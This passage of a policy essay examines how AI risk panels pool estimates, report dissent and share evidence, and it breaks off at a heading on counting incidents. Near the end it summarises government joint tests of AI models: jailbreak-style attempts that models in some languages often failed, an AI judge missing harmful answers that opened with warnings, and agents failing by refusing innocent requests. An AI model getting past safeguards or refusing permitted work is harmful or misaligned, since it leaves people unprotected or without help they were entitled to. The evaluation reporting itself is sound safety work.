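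Broomell and Budescu also built a mathematical model of why experts agree, and found that correlation between the pieces of evidence is central. In their model, two experts who each rely on a different piece of evidence and make no random errors agree exactly as closely as the two pieces do. Two AI panels could therefore cite entirely different benchmarks and still make the same mistake, if models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other.

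Dependence between experts' estimates isn't always harmful. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined expert forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Where experts' central estimates depended on each other, the panels' stated probabilities matched reality less well, but their central estimates had smaller percentage errors. Agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

### How much the AI bodies overlap

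The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel have separate mandates but are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and at least two other panel members advised on the 2026 report.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also uses the Safety Report as a source, citing it or the first of its Key Updates in at least eight places. These include the statements that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, that the tools for governing AI are fragmented, and that AI might help private actors with biological threats. If the Safety Report is wrong on one of these points, the UN report is probably wrong too, so a minister who says that two international panels reached the same finding is partly counting it twice.

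Some of the overlap is less obvious. The UN panel cites other research by several of the Safety Report's writers, including Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor. Both bodies rely on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The panel takes several of its charts from Epoch AI, a research group, and one of Epoch's researchers helped write the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also helped produce the survey behind the panel's central productivity forecast.

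Much of this overlap is sensible, because few people know the field well and a panel that ignored the most thorough existing report would be doing its job badly. But the overlap makes agreement between the two bodies weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be.

We can't yet say how much weaker. Estimating r would require many numerical predictions from both bodies, along with the outcomes, and the UN panel has so far published only a preliminary report and some thematic briefs. For two equally accurate panels, the formula becomes 2/(1 + r), so they count as somewhere between one panel and two if their errors are positively correlated. Guessing a more exact figure could seriously distort the combined estimate, because Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that the combined result is quite sensitive to how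 dependent the sources are.

The overlap in sources also varies by subject. The UN panel did not cite the Safety Report on chatbots and mental health, where the two reports came closest to contradicting each other. This is consistent with shared sources producing some of the agreement elsewhere, but one example is weak evidence. A matching result from a body that ran its own tests, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's finding on chemical and biological risks, should usually count for more than a second report on the same studies.

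### When the votes contradict each other

Panels can also combine their views by voting, without giving any numbers. Suppose three panels agree that a model poses a serious risk only if it has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | The capability exists | Safeguards are inadequate | The risk is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Panel B | Yes | No | No |
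| Panel C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of panels may accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows, even though no panel contradicts itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that no rule, including majority voting, can guarantee consistent answers if it accepts any consistent set of views from each panel, counts all panels equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

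Somebody therefore has to choose whether the votes on the premises or the votes on the conclusion decide the matter. If the government accepts the majority view on each premise and draws the conclusion itself, it has reasons for its decision, but two of the three panels disagree with that decision. If it accepts the majority view on the conclusion, it follows the panels' overall judgement, but the majority views on the premises don't support its decision. An official who wants to restrict the model can accurately quote the first two columns, and a company that wants to release it can accurately quote the third. A practical advantage of voting on the premises is that testers can check each one separately.

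Probabilities have the same problem. Suppose Panel B gives a 90% chance that the capability exists and a 10% chance that the safeguards are inadequate, while Panel C gives 10% and 90%. If each panel treats the two questions as independent, it multiplies its own figures and puts the chance of a serious risk at 9%. If the government instead pools the answers to each question first, it gets 50% for each and multiplies them to get 25%, almost three times the figure both panels agree on. Both pooling formulas give this result.

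This could affect real estimates of AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides an attack into steps, combines experts' estimates for each step, and calculates the overall risk from them. If the experts who think one step is easy tend to think another is hard, the calculated risk could be higher than almost any of them would accept.

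### When to keep the estimates apart

Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to model catastrophic misuse of AI and some kinds of loss of control. These risk models trace the steps from what an AI system can do to the harm that might follow. The participants were moving towards a consensus that the field should expect to need several risk models rather than one.

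Different decisions need different models. To find out whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold, a government needs a model that defines that threshold clearly. To choose between safeguards, it needs one that shows how each safeguard interrupts an attack. Comparing models with different assumptions is also useful. If their results are similar, confidence in those results should rise, and if not, the difference shows which assumptions matter most.

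Jackson and colleagues compare this with climate science and the study of infectious diseases, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging. This is a form of linear pooling that weights each model by its predictive skill. In weather forecasting, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the unadjusted set of models.

The comparison with weather forecasting is only partly convincing. Forecasters soon find out whether they were right, so they can weight each model by its past accuracy. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can score models of AI catastrophes that way, because the catastrophes have not happened. The weights would have to come from somebody's opinion of the models. The IPCC's 2021 treatment of ice sheets, which reported the full spread between methods instead of an average, seems a better precedent for AI risk.

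Models that give different estimates of a risk may still support the same action. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $2 billion and another at $40 billion. The average, $21 billion, is far from both. But if both models rank the same safeguard first, a government can start with that one. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. It doesn't show how much the government should spend, though, and models that share assumptions could easily produce the same wrong ranking.

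Some figures should not be averaged. Many risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so workshop participants thought the models' results might be lower bounds. Averaging a lower bound with another panel's best guess gives a number with no clear meaning. The same is true if the panels defined the outcome differently, as forecasters of AI catastrophe have done. The international AI reports also state many findings in words, which someone would have to convert into numbers before averaging them.

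Even one model's overall estimate may depend on an assumption about how its inputs are correlated. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. An attack with three steps, each with a 20% chance of success, has a 0.8% chance of succeeding overall if the steps are independent, but a 20% chance if they always succeed or fail together. Working out the correlations is laborious, since a model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs to consider and one with 10 inputs has 45.

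Researchers have also tried using language models to simulate experts, because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. But a hundred experts simulated by the same model share its training data, so they may provide little more independent evidence than one expert.

Some of the paper's authors developed the two methods it compares, and one of them, Malcolm Murray, also led a chapter of the 2026 Safety Report. Despite this involvement, the paper's case for using several models is persuasive, partly because the authors admit that little can be done to validate their own models.

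A single figure can leave out why experts disagree. In a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year up to 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, most of the disagreement was within each scenario rather than between scenarios. The experts therefore disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI and much less about how fast AI would advance, which would be more useful for a finance ministry to know than the 1.2% figure.

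Sometimes a government needs one figure, for example to compare the cost of a safeguard with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an attack would cost $20 billion and a safeguard would certainly stop it. If the probability of an attack is 2%, as the first panel estimated, the safeguard is worth $0.4 billion. At the second panel's 20%, it is worth $4 billion. Its value is $2.2 billion under linear pooling and about $1.3 billion under the geometric mean of odds. If the safeguard costs $1 billion, it is worth buying under both formulas, and the government can publish the two panels' estimates next to the pooled one and go ahead. If it costs $2 billion, it is worth buying only under linear pooling, and the government would have to defend its choice of formula as well as its policy.

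## How should an assessment report disagreement?

Readers can compare the reports of two panels that disagree, but when members of a single panel disagree, they have to decide how much of their argument to show in their shared report. The IPCC grades the agreement behind each finding using calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for levels of confidence or ranges of probability. The procedures for the International AI Safety Report let some of its experts add dissent notes, which name or count the members who disagree and give their reasons. The UN panel claims broad agreement without saying who objected to what. When American intelligence agencies could not agree on the origin of COVID-19, each stated its own view.

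| Practice | Example | Does the reader learn who disagrees? | Does the reader learn why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated language | IPCC reports | No | Sometimes, in the chapters behind the summary |
| Dissent notes | Interim Safety Report, 2024 | Yes | Briefly |
| Broad consensus | UN panel, 2026 | No | Only where the text describes a debate |
| Attributed judgements | US intelligence agencies on COVID-19 | Yes, although the 2021 summary withheld the agencies' names | In outline |

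### The IPCC's fixed vocabulary

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the IPCC's authors a common method for rating confidence in a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement in the literature as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula for converting the two ratings into a confidence level.

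Separate ratings for evidence and agreement give readers more information than the confidence level does. Three small studies that agree and twenty large ones that disagree could both lead to "medium confidence", but a government should pay for more studies in the first case and find out why the existing ones disagree in the second.

If authors can estimate a probability, they use a second scale. Other bodies have similar scales with different numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares those of the IPCC, EFSA and NATO, and American intelligence agencies have their own:

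| Term | IPCC | EFSA | NATO | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely ("highly likely" at NATO) | 90–100% | 90–95% | Over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 60–90% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% | 10–40% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely ("highly unlikely" at NATO) | 0–10% | 5–10% | Under 10% | 5–20% |

An event with an 85% chance is "likely" in the first three vocabularies and "very likely" in the fourth. If two AI panels used different vocabularies, they could appear to disagree even when they assigned the same probability.

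Most readers don't know the scales that define terms such as "likely". Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, and that 40% did when people also saw the numbers.

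How an assessment presents the numbers behind its probability terms seems to affect how well readers understand them. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that giving people a conversion table only slightly reduced misreading of such terms. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four formats on 924 people, using the terms from American intelligence reporting. Putting the range in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", helped far more than the other formats. About 66% of readers' interpretations then matched the official meaning, compared with 32% when readers had no guide.

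Budescu (2016) suggested that the IPCC let authors print a narrower range than the label's standard one when the evidence supports it, such as "likely (65–75%)". Readers could then see when two findings with the same label differ in probability.

Confidence levels have a different weakness, because they aren't defined by numbers. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to add little more than "we think that". *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

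The agreement rating describes agreement in the literature, not among authors, which is its main limitation for readers who want to know about dissent. Authors can unanimously report that studies disagree. If they report high agreement in the literature over a colleague's objections, the rating will not show those objections.

### Ireland's two notes

The UK government's 2024 procedures for the Safety Report require it to cover where and why experts in the wider field disagree. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel who still disagree with a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures don't give the writers or the senior advisers this option.

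The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) included a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee on a panel of 32. In the first, Seoighe called the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought its language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the supply of information; regulations that might limit harm in these areas; and assessments of a system's effect on human rights before developers release it. He called the lack of material on these assessments a significant omission.

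The first note is about presentation and the second is mostly about scope. Neither disputes a finding, so a minister could not use them to argue that the interim report had misjudged a risk. The notes may also reflect more than one person's opinion, since Seoighe described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025).

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section of differing views, although a dissent could still appear in a footnote. The option to record dissent seems to have remained open. The UK government (2025) said that the 2025 edition followed the same procedures, and in July 2025, during work on the next edition, the official page still said that the report could note dissenting views.

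A lack of dissenting footnotes does not mean that everyone agreed. In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, published by the UK government, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including the chair. Members who did not ask for a footnote may have had no serious objections, may have persuaded the chair to change the draft, or may have thought a footnote was not worth the trouble. The report could help readers distinguish between these explanations by stating how many members received the final draft, how many replied and how many asked for a note.

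Formal dissent is rare at the IPCC too. Its procedures allow minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, but Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking* says hardly anyone uses them.

Another body, the UN panel, did provide some of what Seoighe asked for. Its 2026 report has chapters that cover human rights, democracy and education.

### Broad consensus without names

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. Its members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the 2026 report, where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".

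A long report can hardly avoid stating that its members do not all agree with every finding. Suppose a report has 50 findings, and each of 40 members has a 95% chance of accepting any one of them. On average, 38 members will accept each finding. But if the chances are independent, each member has only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of accepting all 50, so only about three of the 40 could honestly endorse the whole report.

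The same statement would also fit much weaker agreement. The panel does not define "broad", so a finding with 25 supporters and 15 opponents might qualify. A minister can't tell whether all the members accept a finding or are almost evenly divided on it, though the members themselves probably know.

Leaving out names saves time and helps protect panel members who live in countries where the government might punish a scientist for publicly rejecting the official view on AI, or for supporting it too weakly. But the panel could have protected them almost as well by publishing a count for each main finding, such as "36 of 40 members agree".

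### Separate judgements on the origin of COVID-19

In August 2021 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of American intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory incident was more likely, and analysts at three others could not choose between the two explanations.

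Confidence here describes the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgement, not the probability that it is true. An agency could think there is a 70% chance that a laboratory incident was the cause and still have low confidence because its sources are limited. A reader who took "low confidence" to mean "probably false" would misunderstand the judgement in favour of an animal origin.

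The summary also explained the disagreement, which few scientific assessments do as fully in so little space. The agencies differed in how they weighed intelligence reports and scientific papers, and in how they viewed the gaps in the evidence. They thought they would probably need China's cooperation, including information about the earliest cases, to settle the question.

Attributing each view to a named agency also lets readers see when an agency changes its mind. By June 2023 the Department of Energy had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory incident as the origin of COVID-19. In January 2025 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), previously undecided, did the same with low confidence. It announced its new view two days after a director who had long favoured the laboratory explanation took office, though officials said the review had begun under the previous administration and relied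 on existing evidence. Readers may disagree about how much the new director influenced the change, but they can see which agency changed its view and when. A joint statement that "agencies remain divided" would have hidden these changes, because it would have been true both before and after them.

The drawback is that people start counting agencies as votes. The agencies shared much of their evidence, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent judgements would be. In 2023 the published account also said the FBI and the Department of Energy reached the same conclusion for different reasons. This could mean that two separate lines of evidence point to a laboratory, or that each agency found the other's argument unconvincing. Readers would need to know the reasons to tell which.

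National AI institutes could adopt this format fairly easily. If the British, American and Chinese institutes assessed the same model, each could publish its judgement, its confidence and the tests it relied on. Individual members of a 40-person panel would find it harder, since 40 judgements on each of 50 findings would make 2,000 entries.

### Does consensus hide the extremes?

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that agreement was "no longer as critical to governments as a full exploration of uncertainty". In the authors' view, the IPCC's emphasis on consensus drew attention to the expected outcome. Once a report gives a number for that outcome, policymakers anchor on it and may overlook more extreme possibilities that the consensus left out or played down.

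Oppenheimer and his colleagues used the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise as their main example, because it left out faster flow from the ice sheets. Oppenheimer was hard to dismiss as an outsider, since he had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. The climate scientist James Hansen made a similar complaint. He accepted that caution has its merits in science but warned of "scientific reticence", in which researchers avoid voicing fears about ice sheets until they can prove them (Hansen, 2007). IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* notes that the IPCC sometimes omitted hotly debated items to get its main points across.

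In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to the same journal, other scientists accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had warned in its 2007 report that a larger rise was possible and that its range was not an upper limit. On this view, the IPCC left out a number because it had no sound way to calculate one, not because it was suppressing an opinion to preserve consensus.

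The reply is fair about the authors' motives, but it doesn't answer the point about readers. Readers tend to give a written warning less attention than a number in a table, and planners missed a similar caveat in the 2013 report. The criticism also lost some of its caution as it spread. Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that consensus "may exclude or downplay" extreme possibilities, while Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* said that it "most likely underestimates" the effects of climate change.

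A dissent note alone would not have solved the ice-sheet problem, because planners needed a figure for the bad case. The IPCC supplied one in 2021 by printing a second set of projections, labelled low confidence, beside the main ones. Dissent notes are more useful when members draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

AI panels risk leaving out the views at both extremes. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes some experts who expected AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others who consider it an important but normal technology. A statement both groups could accept, such as "AI may have significant effects on employment", would give a labour ministry almost no information.

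### Does published dissent exaggerate doubt?

Some people defend consensus by arguing that competent scientists who see the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. If they don't, someone may have been biased, or the panel may not have tried hard enough. Hulme points out that many of the IPCC's critics share this belief. They think a single dissenter is enough to discredit the whole panel, so publishing a dissent helps their case.

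People who hold this belief expect too much of science. Hulme cites an experiment, published by Silberzahn and colleagues in 2018, in which 29 teams of analysts used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and nine did not. All the teams were competent, but they had made different reasonable choices about how to analyse the data.

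Hulme also describes the argument that official minority views can strengthen a panel's authority by showing that it gave everyone a fair hearing. Courts publish dissenting opinions, and people still obey the rulings. The comparison is imperfect because a ruling is binding even on people who disagree with it, whereas an assessment can only persuade them.

Experiments suggest that the worry about exaggerated doubt is justified. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which telling Americans about even modest dissent among scientists reduced their support for environmental policy. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) compares experiments on several kinds of uncertainty and finds that reports of expert disagreement tended to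 lower trust or belief in the science, while error ranges and probabilities generally did no harm and sometimes helped.

Publishing a count of the experts on each side only partly solves the problem. In *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, Koehler (2016) told people how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some of them also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on the questions with strong agreement.

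These experiments tested members of the public. Officials who read assessments for a living may be less easily misled, but they also write for ministers and journalists who are as easily misled as the public. A loss of trust is sometimes justified, since readers should trust a finding less if a third of the panel rejects it than if everybody accepts it. The harm comes when one objection from a panel of 40 reduces trust as much as 15 would.

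On balance, panels should publish dissent but keep it in proportion. They should first state how many members dissented, then briefly explain why, and tie the dissent to one finding so that nobody can quote it against the whole report. If a panel hides the dissent, a member who feels ignored can go to a newspaper, and the panel can't control how prominent the dissent appears there.

### Oxford's proposal for the UN panel

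In April 2025, while governments were negotiating the design of the UN panel, three researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions proposed formal rules for dissent in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). They wanted 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government to write an annual report, which an elected council of 40 member states would then review.

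The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 of the 40 states, voted to change it. Any state could add a footnote recording its dissent, much as states attach reservations to parts of a treaty. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus but could approve it by a two-thirds majority if necessary. Companies and civil society groups would have advisory councils, each of which could add a footnote if its members were unanimous.

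Morse and colleagues wanted to give governments enough influence that they would take the report seriously, but not enough to slow it down. At the IPCC, one determined government can hold up a sentence for days, whereas under the Oxford rules it could only add a footnote. Fourteen states acting together could block any change to the scientists' wording.

The same voting threshold creates two weaknesses. Fourteen states could also block approval of the report, and 27 could rewrite a finding without offering evidence. Unlike IPCC authors, the experts in this proposal would have no veto.

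Readers also learn different things from a government's footnote than from a scientist's. If a country with a large AI industry dissented from a finding about the dangers of AI, readers would learn its position but not necessarily anything about the evidence. Requiring a reason and a reference for every footnote would make it easier to tell positions from evidence.

Morse and colleagues proposed that the report include "all credible positions on an issue" when the experts themselves disagreed. This would have addressed much of Oppenheimer's criticism, though somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible. The General Assembly created the panel that August without a council of states, so the footnotes and two-thirds votes were never used.

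### A model entry

Company safety teams already have a template for reporting how many members dissent, why, and what happens next. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models for chemical and biological risks, includes an invented example in which three of eight team members disagree with their colleagues' judgement of a model's risk. One gives more weight to worrying observations than to the measured results, another wants four to six more weeks of testing, and the third expects the model to improve faster than the team assumed. Three outside experts then review the dispute and side with the majority two to one.

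When an assessment panel reports a disagreement, it could also say what evidence would settle it. People who disagree deeply can often agree on that. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* gives the example of open models, where experts differ on how much extra risk the models create but largely agree that extra risk is the right thing to measure.

The entry below applies this to chatbots and mental health. The panel, the votes and the proposed trial are hypothetical.

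| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | There is no clear evidence that the way current chatbots respond to users causes acute mental health crises (limited evidence, medium agreement) |
| Who differs | 5 of 32 members; 25 accept the claim and 2 gave no view. Dissenters may choose whether to be named |
| What all members accept | Some people have died after long exchanges with chatbots, and people who are already unwell may use chatbots more |
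| Reason for the dissent | In several cases the chatbot encouraged the user's delusions or plans. The dissenters consider this some evidence of a causal link |
| Evidence that would settle it | A company randomly gives some users a version that responds more cautiously to signs of distress, and independent researchers compare the rates of crisis |
| What each side would do | The majority will withdraw the claim if the cautious version cuts crises by 20% or more. The dissenters will accept it if the trial rules out a cut of more than about 10% |

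The last two rows need a trial large enough to give an answer. At ChatGPT's weekly rate of 0.07%, 100,000 users in each group would produce about 70 cases with the ordinary version and 56 with a cautious version that prevented a fifth of them. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With a million users in each group, the counts would be about 700 and 560, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. If the two larger groups had equal counts instead, the trial would rule out a reduction of more than about 10%. A result in between would leave the entry unresolved. The researchers would also have to check that the cautious version prevented crises rather than just discouraging people from mentioning them.

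For some findings, nobody could fill in the row on evidence. No experiment can settle how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, and a government that saw a blank row would know not to wait for one. But panels should try to fill in the row before leaving it blank. Even an objection to tone can include a testable claim. Seoighe objected that the interim report's wording might persuade policymakers that nothing they did would matter. Researchers could test this by giving one group of officials the original text and another a more neutral version, then asking both whether they thought government action could reduce the risks.

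## How can panels share evidence and stay independent?

It matters which parts of their work panels share. Sharing a study can resolve a disagreement between two panels if only one of them had seen it. But if the panels agree because they wrote their conclusions together, a government has one opinion rather than two, however many experts signed it.

| Layer | Example from AI | What sharing does |
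|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Scores and full logs from a test of a model | Panels no longer disagree because one of them lacked a result |
| Reviews of the data | A list of every uplift study, with its size, result and weaknesses | Panels no longer disagree because one of them missed or misread a study |
| Judgements | "AI gives novices substantial help in making biological weapons" | Panels no longer disagree even when one of them is wrong |

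Sharing the first two layers removes accidental conflict. If IARC had used the extra animal studies that the EU assessors had on glyphosate, the two bodies could still have disagreed about how to interpret the tumours in mice, but not about which studies to include.

Sharing judgements removes the check that a second panel provides. Suppose each of two panels has a 10% chance of drawing the wrong yes-or-no conclusion from good data. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. They disagree 18% of the time, and the government then knows to look further. If the second panel adopts the first one's conclusion, both are wrong 10% of the time, with no disagreement to alert the government. Real panels fall between these cases because their mistakes are partly correlated.

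A shared review carries some of the same danger, since one misread study will mislead everyone who relies on the review. Spot checks help catch such mistakes. If 10 of the 200 entries in a review are wrong, a second panel that rechecks 20 at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rechecking 40 raises the chance to 90% and takes a fifth of the work of redoing the review.

### Shared models and shared guidelines

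Climate scientists have shared the first layer since 1995 through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Dozens of teams run their own climate models on the same scenarios, with the same greenhouse gas levels, and publish the output in a common format that anyone can download. If two models project different amounts of warming, the reason can't be that one team assumed higher emissions.

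CMIP leaves others to judge what its model results mean. In its latest completed round, the models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered these estimates alongside past temperatures and the physics of clouds, and judged that the likely range was 2.5°C to 4°C. Another panel could download the same output and reach a different view. However, some of the models share computer code, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

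In medicine, panels can share the second layer using a method called GRADE-ADOLOPMENT. A national panel starts from an existing guideline based on a good review. It updates the review if there are newer studies, adds local information such as costs and patients' values, and fills in its own evidence-to-decision table. It then adopts the original recommendation, adapts it, or writes a new one. Saudi Arabia's health ministry produced guidelines this way with researchers from McMaster University in Canada.

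For example, a country where women in their forties die of breast cancer at half the American rate could accept the American finding that screening cuts those deaths by about 12%. It should then expect screening to prevent about half as many deaths. It might reasonably start screening at 50, and so disagree with the American panel's recommendation while accepting the same trial results.

The same approach would suit AI risks that vary between countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that a scam in East Africa might involve mobile payments in a local language. A Kenyan panel could take an international review of AI-assisted fraud and add tests in Kiswahili, instead of starting again or accepting a conclusion based mostly on evidence in English.

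### The EU's chemicals platform

The EU has made sharing chemical data a legal duty. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, establishes a common data platform on chemicals. The platform will link data from five agencies, including EFSA and EMA, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Establishing a common data platform on chemicals in Europe* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU describes the aim as a "common knowledge base on chemicals" for risk assessors.

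The law is in force, but the platform is not running yet, so there is no evidence on whether it reduces conflict between agencies. According to *EU to establish unified chemicals data platform by 2029*, a summary by the consultancy CIRS Group, the platform must open with all its core datasets by 2 January 2029, and the agencies have until 2036 to add data from before 2026.

It would not have settled EFSA and EMA's dispute over bisphenol A, because the agencies disagreed about how to interpret the same mouse studies. But the regulation also requires EU-wide surveys of people's exposure to chemicals, starting by 2030, which could help supply the current exposure figures the agencies lacked.

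### Joint tests of AI models

The closest thing to CMIP in AI is a series of joint tests by government institutes. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, but China is not a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* later announced that the members had renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator.

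| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 in the multilingual test | 73% to 83% on the same reading test, depending on the institute |
| Second, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | 10 | 85% and 74% of answers acceptable |
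| Third, mid-2025: fraud and leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks per language | 9 | Agents acted safely in 46% and 23% of tasks |
| Third, mid-2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking challenges | Not a focus | Very different on the two sets of challenges |

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama the same set of school mathematics problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams shared their code and logs to find out why. They traced the gap to limits on how much the model could write and to the way their programs extracted the final answer from its text. Correcting for this raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

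The gap on the reading test, by contrast, came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The Singaporean team added four worked examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and got 82.7. The British score is a better guide to how the model performs for someone who makes no special effort, and the American score to what it can do with expert prompting. If two panels each cited a different one of these scores, they might seem to disagree about the model.

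In the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but privacy safeguards were weaker in English. Safeguards against attempts to trick the models were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these attempts.

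The institutes used a third AI model to judge the answers and then had people check them. Its judgments differed from theirs on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, most often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. People also had to interpret the law. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

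The third exercise tested agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report much lower pass rates than in the second and suggest that agents may be harder to make safe. The comparison is shaky because, as they caution, the models and tasks differed. Agents also failed if they refused an innocent request or, in some tasks, if they could not use their tools. About 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in technical failure. The pass rate therefore measures competence as well as safety, and an incompetent but harmless agent could score badly.

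For the hacking challenges, the institutes changed one setting at a time to see how each affected the results. The choice of challenges had the largest effect. With the standard instructions, the two models solved roughly 57% and 68% of one set but 8% and 11% of the other. Changing the instructions had no significant effect, although the American instructions seemed to help on the reading test in the first exercise. Making the output more random lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's.

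Logs were as important as scores. A search of the logs found signs of trouble with the test computers, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A panel that received only the final scores would have attributed all these failures to the models.

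The institutes have learned more from these exercises about testing than about any particular model. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which results belong to which, and Seah and colleagues don't name any. An assessment panel can therefore reuse the methods but can't cite the results for a given product. The United States helped lead the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two.

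The network published its first shared guidance in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers always to score answers the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. Following this advice would have explained the gap on the reading test without removing it. The guidance does not cover uplift studies, tests of safeguards or tests of how models tend to behave, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. The disputes about biological weapons and loss of control depend largely on these kinds of evidence. The network plans to give agents particular attention next.

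### Counting incidents

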